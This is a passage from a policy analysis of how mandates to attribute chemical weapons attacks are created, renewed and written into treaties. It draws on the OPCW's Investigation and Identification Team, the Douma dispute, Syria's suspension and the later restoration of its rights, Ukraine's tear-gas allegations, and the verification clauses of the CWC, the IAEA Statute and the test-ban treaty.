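The dispute over Douma nevertheless shows that some form of correction is needed. In April 2018 more than 40 people died in a reported chemical attack in Douma, a town on the outskirts of Damascus, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syria in response. The FFM concluded in March 2019 that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how the organisation had reached this conclusion.

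One of them, Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders found at the site. He thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that he apparently did this work without formal approval. The OPCW replied that his study concerned responsibility, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and told him to give it to the IIT.

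The other was Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist and the main author of the team's first draft. His chief complaint was that the final report did not mention FFM members' consultation with German military toxicologists in June 2018. According to *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026), leaked documents show that the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death because the victims had apparently collapsed at once and foamed rapidly at the mouth. Whelan (2026) writes that he raised the omission with the Director-General, Fernando Arias, in March 2019, and that he wanted to challenge bias in the investigation, not to settle whether an attack had happened. Al-Bab points out that Whelan's draft had not ruled out a chemical attack.

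After Henderson's study leaked, the OPCW opened an inquiry and interviewed 29 witnesses. Its February 2020 report accused both men of "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality", although it found insufficient evidence that Whelan had leaked the study. The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff.

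The tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, it set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. He had asked for €350,000. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. Whelan and Maté say the tribunal ordered the OPCW to withdraw the decision against him, while Al-Bab understands that it also wanted the OPCW to withdraw its report on the leaks.

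The judgment did not decide what happened in Douma, as both Al-Bab, a critic of Whelan's supporters, and Almassian, who takes Whelan's side, agree. But the OPCW stated in its submissions that Whelan's letters contained information from toxicology experts that was not in the published final report. Maté treats this as an admission of a cover-up. The statement confirms that the FFM left the information out, but it does not explain why or show that the FFM's conclusion was wrong. The omission is still a serious fault, because readers of the report could not know that experts had disagreed with its account of the deaths, or judge the FFM's reasons for setting their opinion aside.

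A renewal vote would have been a poor way to deal with that fault, and other procedures are narrower. The vote would have made governments choose between keeping the FFM as it was and losing it, without letting them correct the one report in dispute.

| Procedure | Who decides | What it can change | Example from the Syrian cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Governments | Whether the body continues | The vetoes of 2017 ended the JIM but left its findings in place |
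| Review | A second team of investigators | A finding | The IIT examined Douma again and reported in 2023 |
| Audit | Outside specialists | Methods in later cases | Japan's draft of 2017 would have required proposals on the JIM's methods, though from officials |
| Appeal | Judges | A single decision | The tribunal set aside the sanctions against Whelan |

The tribunal corrected a specific error and gave its reasons while the OPCW continued its work. The appeal was slow, taking about six years by Whelan's account. It protected only his rights as an employee, and the tribunal had no power to correct the science.

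The IIT's review went further into the evidence and concluded in 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the Douma attack. The IIT consulted a different toxicologist, who found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine in very high concentrations. Maté objects that this expert assessed selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos. The IIT also belongs to the same Secretariat as the FFM, so its review was unlikely to satisfy anyone who distrusted the organisation. An audit by outside scientists with access to the confidential file would have answered the complaint more directly.

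Even the critics asked for less than closure. A panel that heard Whelan's evidence in Brussels in 2019 called for the investigators to present their differing observations to the member states. Whelan still describes the OPCW as "an extraordinary body" and blames a few people in key positions.

### Closing bodies that have finished their work

Political bodies are bad at ending what they start. In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched the UN80 reform programme, which included a study of how member states create and review mandates. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946 that gave UN bodies tasks. Nearly 4,000 of these documents appear in current budget papers. About 86% of active mandates have no end date or termination review, according to Global Observatory's *The Mandate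 Trap* (2025), and more than 30% of the General Assembly's topics from 1990 were still on its agenda in 2024.

Reviewing old mandates individually has not solved this. After a summit in 2005, member states asked for a review of every mandate more than five years old. The United Nations report calls that process "ultimately unmanageable" and says the problems it identified have since worsened. Guterres told the Assembly that effective reviews are "the exception, not the rule", as quoted in Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). This is good evidence for expiry dates, because a mandate with an end date closes without anyone having to find the time and the votes to abolish the body.

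But the same figures show that a renewal vote can mean little. The Assembly adopts many resolutions year after year, and Global Observatory reports that more than half repeat over 80% of the earlier text. Delegates who vote every year on almost identical wording are not examining whether the work is still needed.

A count of all UN mandates may also be weak evidence about investigations. In *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, Chen (2025) criticises the study for not distinguishing between types of mandate. An unnecessary annual report wastes staff time, and an unnecessary inquiry also wastes money, but closing a necessary inquiry too early can leave a violator unnamed.

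Twelve civil society organisations made a related objection in their *Joint NGO Submission* (2026), which the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) published during the negotiations. They argued that human rights mandates should last as long as the violations and their causes, and that renewal should not depend on consensus when a government under investigation can withhold it. They also warned against treating a government's refusal to cooperate as a sign that a mandate has failed, because such refusal is often part of the reason for creating one. They accepted periodic renewal votes at longer intervals.

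The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution at the end of March 2026 by 168 votes to 4. RTP's *Aprovada resolução que dá continuidade às reformas das Nações Unidas* lists Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia as voting against. Russia wanted states, not the Secretary-General, to initiate reviews, according to ZENIT's *UN Members to Lose Power to Secretary General* (2026). The text, which appears in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026), commits members to drafting mandates with review clauses and timelines, but calls for "retirement clauses" only "as appropriate". After a year of work on mandates that never end, members therefore left expiry to be decided case by case.

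Syria shows why a fixed date is a poor guide to when an investigation is finished. Assad's government had long stopped cooperating meaningfully when it fell in December 2024. The new authorities have given the OPCW 37 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents, Al-Bab reports, and OPCW staff have visited more than 20 suspected chemical weapons sites since March 2025. Nobody yet knows whether this material will identify more attackers. If the IIT's mandate had been limited to five years in 2018, it would have needed renewal in 2023, and the case for renewing it would have had to rest on evidence that investigators could not yet get.

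## The case for an open-ended mandate: the Investigation and Identification Team

Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal in November 2017 and could have blocked any successor proposed in the Security Council. Governments that wanted attribution to continue therefore turned to the OPCW, where Russia has one vote among 193. In June 2018 they won a mandate with no end date, and the team working under it has continued past the fall of the Assad government, which it has named as the perpetrator more often than any other party.

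### The special session of June 2018

On 30 May 2018 eleven states, including the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany and Japan, asked for a special session of the Conference. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela opposed it. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* cites a joint statement in which the five doubted that the eleven really cared about meeting their commitments under the Convention.

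The session opened on 26 June, with 152 states taking part, and closed the following evening. Delegates had to vote even on the agenda, which they adopted by 98 votes to 9, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018).

The United Kingdom submitted a draft decision with the support of thirty other states. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment. British and French delegates spoke against all five amendments, and all five failed, each with no more than 23 votes in favour and between 76 and 79 against. The Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Russia and China had earlier withdrawn a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British draft was adopted.

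Some states did not side with the same camp on every vote. India voted against every amendment and then against the draft itself. Uruguay, whose ambassador had complained in the Security Council about the gap in the JIM's work, also voted against every amendment but did not vote for the draft. Algeria, Azerbaijan and Cuba supported all five amendments but did not vote against the draft.

### Counting the votes

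The draft passed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Abstentions do not count under the Conference's two-thirds rule, so it needed 71 of the 106 votes cast and received 11 more than required.

The draft passed because abstentions did not count as votes. If the 26 abstentions had counted, the draft would have needed 88 of 132 votes, six more than it received. It would also have failed if 18 of the abstainers had voted no, because its 82 votes would have been less than two thirds of the 124 cast. The 82 supporters made up 42% of the OPCW's members, so the draft would have fallen 47 votes short under the Executive Council's rule, which requires two thirds of the whole membership.

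The same rule protects the decision from repeal, which would need at least two votes in favour for every vote against. The 24 states that opposed the decision in 2018 could therefore repeal it on their own only if no more than 12 states voted to keep the mandate.

In November 2018 Russia and China, which opposed the June decision, asked the Conference to have the Executive Council convene a working group to review proposals for carrying it out. Their proposal asked for much less than repeal, but it won only 30 votes and needed 75. The OPCW was by then planning a team of ten specialists, The Moscow Times (2018) reported.

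| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British draft on attribution, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 | Adopted |
| Russian and Chinese draft for a review, November 2018 | 30 | 82 | 31 | 75 | Rejected |
| Suspension of Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 | Adopted |

These results complicate the argument for an open-ended mandate. The IIT's supporters won each vote by well over two to one, so they would probably have won a renewal vote in those years. Moving the decision from the Security Council to the Conference had already removed the veto, and that change alone might have kept the investigation going.

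The missing end date protected the IIT in a narrower way. Its supporters did not have to assemble a two-thirds majority again after each report while the accused government and its allies lobbied uncommitted states. Between 26 and 34 states abstained in each of the three votes, enough to endanger a renewal if many of them had voted against it. Under an open-ended mandate, those states could abstain or stay away without putting the team at risk.

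### What the Conference authorised

In the second paragraph of the decision, C-SS-4/DEC.3, members condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. They ordered the OPCW to identify attackers only in Syria.

That order, in paragraph 10, covers both past and future attacks in Syria. The paragraph does not mention an Investigation and Identification Team. The Secretariat chose that form, and the wording leaves it free to reorganise the work. By May 2026 the Secretariat was conducting attribution through an Office of Special Missions, which also handles fact-finding in Syria and checks the country's declaration of its weapons, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Putting these tasks in one office may save effort, but it makes attribution a less independent check on the fact-finding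 that precedes it.

Paragraph 19 is much broader in scope but much weaker in effect. Members affirmed that whenever someone uses a chemical weapon on a state party's territory, those responsible "should be identified". They also recognised the "added value" of an independent investigation by the Secretariat. But they did not instruct the Secretariat to carry one out, so the paragraph is an aim rather than a mandate.

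Under paragraph 20, the Director-General "can" provide technical expertise to states investigating attacks on their own territory, whereas the Secretariat "shall" pursue attribution in Syria. The Director-General may bring in outside specialists, but the state has to request the help and remains in charge of the inquiry.

Russia and Iran denied that the Conference had the power to give the OPCW this role at all.

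### How the IIT works

In June 2019 the Secretariat explained the team's method to the Executive Council in the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team Established by Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2019). The IIT could investigate an attack in Syria if the FFM had found use or likely use of a chemical weapon and the JIM had not already named a perpetrator. The FFM had confirmed at least 39 such incidents since April 2014. The JIM had attributed six, which left at least 33 for the IIT to consider.

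The IIT chose nine of these to start with, considering the number of casualties, how much information the FFM had gathered, the chances of finding more and, where possible, the chemical involved. One was the attack on Kafr Zita of 18 April 2014, which the JIM had investigated without reaching a conclusion. Paragraph 10 is unclear about such cases, because it refers to those on which the JIM "has not issued a report", and the JIM had reported on Kafr Zita. The Secretariat took the phrase to mean cases in which the JIM had not settled who was responsible.

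This reading is sensible because an earlier inquiry's lack of evidence does not permanently prevent investigators from identifying who carried out an attack. But it also shows that staff can influence the scope of an open-ended mandate by interpreting it. Under a renewable mandate, governments that disagreed could have insisted on clearer wording at the next renewal. The IIT's critics would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Conference to correct the interpretation.

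The investigators look for evidence that connects a chemical or a weapon with whoever used it:

- chemical markers that may show where a substance came from
- markings on munitions and their physical characteristics
- the means of delivery, such as an aircraft or artillery
- flight paths and the trajectories of munitions

The team may gather material from any relevant source, and must consider information from Syria and others on the possible explanations for an attack. It can also reassess the reliability of what the FFM collected, which is an improvement on the JIM, which accepted the FFM's material without reassessing it.

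In 2019, the team's staff and supporting personnel came from thirteen countries, including Kenya, South Korea, Serbia, Brazil and Canada, but none came from a permanent member of the Security Council. This choice of nationalities removed one obvious ground for alleging bias, although governments could still object to the institution that employed the investigators.

The IIT uses a single threshold of evidence, whereas the JIM used three grades. According to the 2019 document, the IIT would try to identify perpetrators only where it had "reasonable grounds to suspect" someone's involvement. In its 2026 finding on Kafr Zita, the OPCW used the firmer phrase "reasonable grounds to believe". That standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would normally require. A single threshold is easier to apply consistently, but readers have to work out from the evidence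 in each report whether a finding barely meets it or has overwhelming support.

The Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General receive the reports, but the IIT can begin its next case whatever they think of the last one. The team relies on Article VII of the Convention, which legally binds every state party to assist the Secretariat, but Assad's government refused the team access.

### Five reports in six years

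By January 2026 the IIT had published findings on seven attacks. It attributed six to the Syrian air force and one to ISIL.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Who the IIT held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force, using an Su-22 aircraft |
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, using a helicopter |
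| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force, using an Su-22 aircraft |
| Second, April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, using a helicopter |
| Third, January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, using at least one helicopter |
| Fourth, February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL |
| Fifth, January 2026 | Kafr Zita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, using a helicopter |

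The Brussels Times reported that a helicopter released a cylinder of chlorine at Kafr Zita, injuring 35 people whom investigators could name and affecting dozens more. The attack was not on the IIT's original list, and it was separate from the two April 2014 attacks in the same town that the JIM had failed to resolve.

The findings broadly match the JIM's. Both bodies held Syrian forces responsible for dropping chlorine from helicopters and sarin from aircraft, and both attributed mustard attacks on Marea to ISIL. Because the two bodies had different staff and legal authority, it is harder to blame the results on a biased panel. However, the two sets of findings are not fully independent, because both bodies started from incidents that the FFM had confirmed.

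The IIT has been slower than the JIM. It made seven attributions in roughly six and a half years, while the JIM made six in two years, despite losing months of its mandate to recruitment and a late renewal. Of the 33 incidents open to the IIT in 2019, at least 27 still have no named perpetrator. Syria's refusal of access and the size of the team partly explain this. But the IIT also had no reporting deadline, and one might have produced some results sooner.

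The long intervals between attacks and findings are nevertheless the best argument for a mandate with no end date. The Marea report appeared more than eight years after the attack, and the Kafr Zita report more than nine. A body on one-year terms would have needed eight or nine renewals to publish them. A government that expects an inquiry to expire can also hide documents and delay access until it does. Delaying helps less when the body can return to the case after the government has changed, as the IIT now can.

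An open-ended mandate also lets investigators wait out interruptions, as recent work in Syria shows. The OPCW's staff left the country on 17 March 2026 because of threats in the region, and it postponed all the fact-finding interviews and site visits planned between late February and April until June. Fact-finding must come before attribution in these cases, so delaying one delays the other. An interruption of several months would have used up a large part of a one-year mandate, as the JIM's slow start had done. Under an open-ended mandate, the investigators could continue analysing documents in The Hague until fieldwork resumed.

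### From the first report to Syria's suspension

The first report had consequences because governments were willing to act on it. On 9 July 2020, three months after its publication, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to meet three demands, but Syria met none of them. Syria had to declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, and settle the outstanding questions about its original declaration.

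The Conference responded with the suspension of April 2021, nine days after the IIT's second report. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* gives the result as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so supporters needed 68 of the other 102 votes. They had gained only five votes since the June 2018 vote, while the opposition had lost nine. The IIT's reports may have persuaded some doubtful governments, but the two votes were on different questions, and Syria had by then also ignored a formal deadline.

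In November 2023 the Conference went further and adopted collective measures, proposed by 48 countries, to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria and support the international bodies investigating attacks there (OPCW, 2023). Members based the decision on Syria's continued possession and use of chemical weapons.

A renewable body could have produced the same report in April 2020. But because the IIT's mandate was open-ended, Syria and its allies had no renewal vote they could use to close it while the other members debated penalties. They could oppose the suspension but not stop the investigations that followed.

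### What inspectors found in May 2026

In early May 2026 the OPCW sent a team to several undeclared sites in the north of Syria's coastal area and in central Syria. On 24 May the Director-General reported that the team had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. It had also found chemicals and related equipment, which specialists were still analysing.

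Inspectors have now found munitions that the former Syrian government did not declare. Investigators had inferred from attacks that hidden stocks existed, and the discovery supports one conclusion that members drew from the earlier findings. In June 2018 they reasoned that if Syria had used sarin after claiming to have given up its arsenal, it must have failed to declare and destroy all its weapons.

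They do not yet corroborate the finding on any particular attack. To link a bomb still in storage to one dropped on Ltamenah, investigators would need the kinds of evidence the IIT already uses, such as the same design, similar markings or matching chemical traces. Even a perfect match would mainly show that the weapon came from the state's arsenal. Investigators would still need flight records or orders to identify the unit that used it, and the newly found documents may not contain them.

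Similar caution applies to other discoveries. Laboratories detected a chemical warfare agent in samples taken from buried barrels in August 2025, and a second agent in samples taken in January 2026. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before the OPCW could establish what they were, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Several chlorine attacks used cylinders, but it would be wrong to assume that the missing ones had the same purpose.

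The investigators also have to protect this evidence because the effort to make Syria safe can destroy it. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published a British statement welcoming the verified destruction of 42 chemical munitions in August 2026. Investigators can't examine a munition after it is destroyed, so the OPCW and Syria have been discussing destruction procedures that preserve evidence of past use. A body with continuing authority to attribute attacks makes this easier because it remains responsible for deciding what evidence the investigation needs.

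### Restoring Syria's rights

Under the 2021 decision, the Conference was to restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had met all three demands. In November 2025, nearly a year after Assad fell, members loosened this condition by authorising the Executive Council to restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made". They stated that this would not set a precedent. On 24 May 2026 the Director-General reported that Syria had not completed any of the three demands.

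The Council did so on 9 July 2026. Qatar had submitted the proposal with 66 co-sponsors (Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). Members adopted it by consensus, citing the new government's cooperation, including an amended declaration of the country's chemical weapons, help with inspections and first steps towards destroying what remained (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

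It was reasonable to treat the new authorities differently from the government that had ordered the deception, although they inherited its obligations. But the decision also shows why attribution should not depend on diplomatic relations. By 2026 many governments wanted to reward Syria for cooperating. If the IIT had needed renewal that summer, some might have preferred to close the investigation into Syria's past as a further gesture. Because the mandate had no end date, the Council could restore Syria's vote without deciding anything about the IIT. The new authorities have in any case said they remain willing to give the OPCW access to witnesses and sites.

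### Why the IIT cannot investigate in Ukraine

The open-ended mandate solved the problem of expiry for one country. When Ukraine published its national report in November 2026, it said it had documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. States may use tear gas for policing but not as a method of warfare.

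The report highlighted a September 2024 incident in which Ukraine said a Russian drone had dropped a tear gas grenade into a trench held by Ukrainian troops. Investigators collected samples there, and OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed that they contained CS, a common tear gas. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reported that the laboratories did the tests at Ukraine's request.

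This is the division of labour that members set out in paragraph 20, with national authorities leading and the OPCW contributing expertise. It produced strong evidence that CS was present. The conclusion about responsibility was less independent, because laboratory analysis cannot show which army flew the drone. That part of the case came from Ukraine, which is at war with the state it accuses.

Russia used this weakness in its reply. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained of documents "whose origin cannot be verified" and said that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted*. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. An OPCW attribution team could examine both sets of claims, as the IIT did with Syria's, though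 Russia would probably dispute the team's findings too.

On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for "the identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW". Their statement did not give the organisation a mandate. OPCW members could grant one for Ukraine alone or for attacks on any state party's territory.

The Conference that met from 23 to 27 November elected Poland and Estonia to the two Eastern European seats on the Executive Council, with 117 and 111 votes. Russia received 46 votes and failed to win a seat for the fourth year running, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Neither TASS nor The Straits Times mentioned a vote on attribution in Ukraine in their coverage of the session up to 26 November.

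The election gives a rough idea of how such a vote might go. If the 46 states that supported Russia all opposed a new mandate, its sponsors would need 92 votes. Both winning candidates received more than that. But electing Poland or Estonia is a much easier decision for a government than authorising an inquiry into Russia, and support can fall quickly when the question becomes more serious. In June 2018, 98 states voted to adopt the agenda of the special session, but only 82 voted for the mandate the next day.

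If OPCW members cannot agree, the IIT continues its work in Syria. No such mandate exists for Ukraine, so the same disagreement leaves the OPCW without authority to name anyone there. Supporters would have to win a two-thirds majority after Ukraine has already accused a powerful member, when every government knows whom the investigators might blame.

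## The case for writing the mandate into the treaty

If a treaty includes a mandate to investigate who broke it, states consent once, before anyone has accused them, and a state under investigation cannot later end the inquiry by withholding its agreement. Governments that want the OPCW to name whoever is using tear gas in Ukraine now have to win a vote on an accusation against Russia. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had included a mandate to identify violators from the start, every member, including Russia, would have accepted it on joining, and the Secretariat could have started work without a vote.

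### Why the founding moment matters

States know less about who will break a treaty when they negotiate it than they do later. In the earlier example of ten states and one violator, all ten could expect to gain from an inquiry if none of them knew whom the investigators would name. States are closer to that position during the founding negotiations than at any later vote, although a government that already plans to cheat has a good idea of how likely it is to be named.

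Negotiators also have more to offer at the start. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 units to a government because its rivals disarm, and a clause on naming violators would leave it 3 units worse off. If the original treaty includes the clause, the government still gains 7 by joining. If the founders leave the clause out and propose it five years later, the government already has its 10 units and would lose 3 by accepting, so it votes no.

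The opportunity to write a mandate into the treaty may not return. Negotiations on the CWC began in 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, and lasted more than a decade. The US National Defense University credits the "more benign" international climate after the Cold War with allowing them to succeed. Members trying to add a major new investigative power to the Convention today would have to negotiate it while the United Kingdom calls Russia the gravest threat to the treaty.

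However, early consent doesn't guarantee a strong clause, because the states most likely to be investigated also help negotiate the treaty. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that during the 1996 talks on a nuclear test ban, the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with each other on important parts of the treaty's scope and verification. The preamble was one of the few parts that states without nuclear weapons still hoped to influence.

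A treaty's founders also design it for the dangers they know. The CWC's negotiators were trying to eliminate large state arsenals, and inspectors who find tonnes of nerve agent in a government depot have little need for a separate inquiry into whose it is. The negotiators were not chiefly concerned with poisonings that use tiny amounts of a chemical, or with attacks by non-state groups, according to the Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020).

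### How hard it is to add the power later

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can propose an amendment. An Amendment Conference meets if, within 30 days, at least a third of the members (65 of 193) support considering the proposal. To pass, the amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members (97 states), with none against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it, and it takes effect for all members 30 days after the last of these ratifications.

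A single negative vote can therefore defeat an amendment, and a state that expects to be accused can cast it. Abstentions don't count as negative votes, so supporters could try to persuade opponents to abstain, but a government with something to hide has a strong reason to vote against. The 2018 decision that led to the IIT would have failed on both counts as an amendment, with 24 negative votes and 15 too few in favour.

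The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a less demanding rule. Two thirds of the members voting in the General Conference can approve an amendment, which takes effect for every member once two thirds of all members have accepted it under their own constitutional procedures. No single state can block the change, but a member unwilling to accept it may leave. Collecting the acceptances can take much longer than winning the vote. Several early amendments took effect, but one edition of the Statute still lists an amendment of 1 October 1999 as "not in force".

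The amendment rule also determines how hard it would be to remove an attribution clause. Under the CWC's rule, a single government that supported the clause could block its removal, however many others opposed it. Under the IAEA's rule, a large majority could remove it, given time. Both rules give more protection than the IIT has now, since the Conference could end the IIT's mandate at a single session. The drawback of the CWC's rule is that it would also make a badly drafted clause hard to fix.

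A treaty that omits attribution leaves its members with weaker options. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, two or more states can arrange inspections among themselves by mutual consent. If a government gives an inadequate answer to another's doubts, the Executive Council can have a group of experts examine the available data and report the facts. But an accused state can refuse the inspection, and the experts may have little to examine if it withholds information. Members can also try to create the power to attribute violations by a two-thirds vote in the Conference, as they did in 2018, but that led to a dispute over whether the treaty permits it. They cannot make attribution part of the treaty itself if even one state objects.

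### Who names the violator in three treaties

Three existing texts show how much of this power states have been willing to write down.

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute covers nuclear safeguards, the checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to military use. Inspectors determine whether the state is complying and report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct any breach "which it finds to have occurred", and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board makes the formal finding. This takes a simple majority of the governors voting, so no state has a veto.

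A nuclear inspectors' report effectively identifies the violator, because safeguards cover specific facilities and materials in a particular state. If plutonium is missing from a reactor site, the responsible government is rarely in doubt. But after a chemical attack in a civil war, investigators can establish that someone used sarin without knowing which side did.

Article IX of the CWC lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control to settle a question about compliance. The Director-General chooses the team, which cannot include nationals of either state. The team reports the facts it found and assesses how much access the inspected state gave. The Executive Council then decides whether that state broke the Convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection.

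The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) divides the work in a similar way. Its secretariat is responsible for a worldwide monitoring system that detects seismic waves, underwater and low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles. The secretariat analyses the data and gives every member access to the raw and processed versions. Any member can request an on-site inspection to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place. The inspectors must also, "to the extent possible", gather facts that might help identify the violator. The location alone may not show who was responsible, because the inspection area can lie outside any state's territory, for example in the open ocean. The Executive Council still decides whether anyone broke the treaty.

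| | IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | CWC, Article IX | Test-ban treaty, Article IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The agency's inspectors | Any member state | Any member state |
| Vote before an inspection | None under this clause | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it within 12 hours | Needs 30 of 51 Council members within 96 hours |
| What inspectors report | Any non-compliance | Facts and the degree of access | Facts, including any that may help identify a violator |
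| Who formally names the violator | Board of Governors, by a majority of those voting | Executive Council, by 28 votes of 41 | Executive Council, by 34 votes of 51 |

None of these clauses gives professional staff the final word or creates a team like the IIT, whose main job is to identify perpetrators. The test-ban treaty comes closest in wording and the IAEA Statute in practice. The case for writing an attribution mandate into a treaty therefore has to rely on experience with inspection, a related but less accusatory power.

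The voting rules also show that a power written into a treaty can still depend on new political approval each time it is used. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead when the Council is divided. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 of the 51 Council members can prevent an inspection by declining to support it, so starting one is much like renewing a mandate. Once inspectors have arrived, their authority works like a standing mandate. They must send a progress report within 25 days of the Council's approval, but their work continues unless 26 members vote to stop it.

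Test-ban inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may have their observations attached to the report. A small provision like this would have helped in the Douma dispute, because readers could have seen a dissent such as Brendan Whelan's without needing leaked documents.

### Powers that states do not use

Between 1997 and 2021 no state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although governments accused one another of violating it. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantanamo Bay. States also did not invoke the treaty's procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons. In Syria they relied instead on bodies they created for the purpose. Critics can reasonably ask what the founders gained by writing these powers into the treaty.

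Part of the explanation is that a government has to request a challenge inspection. The OPCW cannot itself demand access to a suspect site under the Convention, as FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, points out, and *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* likewise stresses that the right belongs to states. The government making the request must supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. It also invites a counter-accusation, and may have to pay some of the costs if the Council finds that it abused the procedure.

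An inspection may also fail to settle the matter, and a government that makes a public accusation and then finds nothing has helped the state it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the inspected state up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, but they may not search people leaving or their private cars. Inside, the state can cover equipment, log off computers and limit what inspectors test for, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way. National law can add another step. In the United States, if a site's owner refuses consent, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.

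*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) nevertheless argues that the United States should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. A request would have been a lawful way to test the procedure, and much less dangerous than airstrikes. But the inspectors would have reported facts and left the finding of non-compliance to the Executive Council, where 14 members could have blocked it by withholding their votes.

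Staff who can start an inquiry themselves do not need an accuser, but they may still be reluctant to act. The IAEA can itself call for a special inspection when the information a state has provided is not enough for the agency to do its job, but it has very rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992. In February 1993 the agency asked for access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A request for a special inspection signals that ordinary cooperation has failed, so officials have good reason to try quieter methods first.

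Routine inspections happen all the time under both treaties, so writing a power into a treaty does not mean it will go unused. Unlike challenge inspections, routine ones involve no accusation. Attribution can never be that neutral, but it can begin automatically. The IIT, for example, can take up a case once the FFM has found likely use, without any government making an accusation. A treaty clause that worked the same way would avoid the main weakness of challenge inspection. The IIT's record suggests that staff with such a power do use it, even if slowly.

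### Keeping the text up to date

A treaty clause may become obsolete if a single state can block changes to it. The CWC's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, reflect the weapons of the twentieth century, according to *Looking ahead adapting verification* (2024). The schedules also shape what inspectors look for and how the OPCW tests the laboratories it relies on. A state undergoing a challenge inspection may restrict sample analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, so inspectors could miss a new agent that isn't on the schedules.

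The Convention's drafters anticipated the problem by putting technical detail in annexes, which members can change without a full amendment. The Director-General evaluates a proposed change within 60 days, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified. The process takes about fourteen months. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the Conference, where two thirds of those voting can approve it, whereas an objection to an amendment would defeat it.

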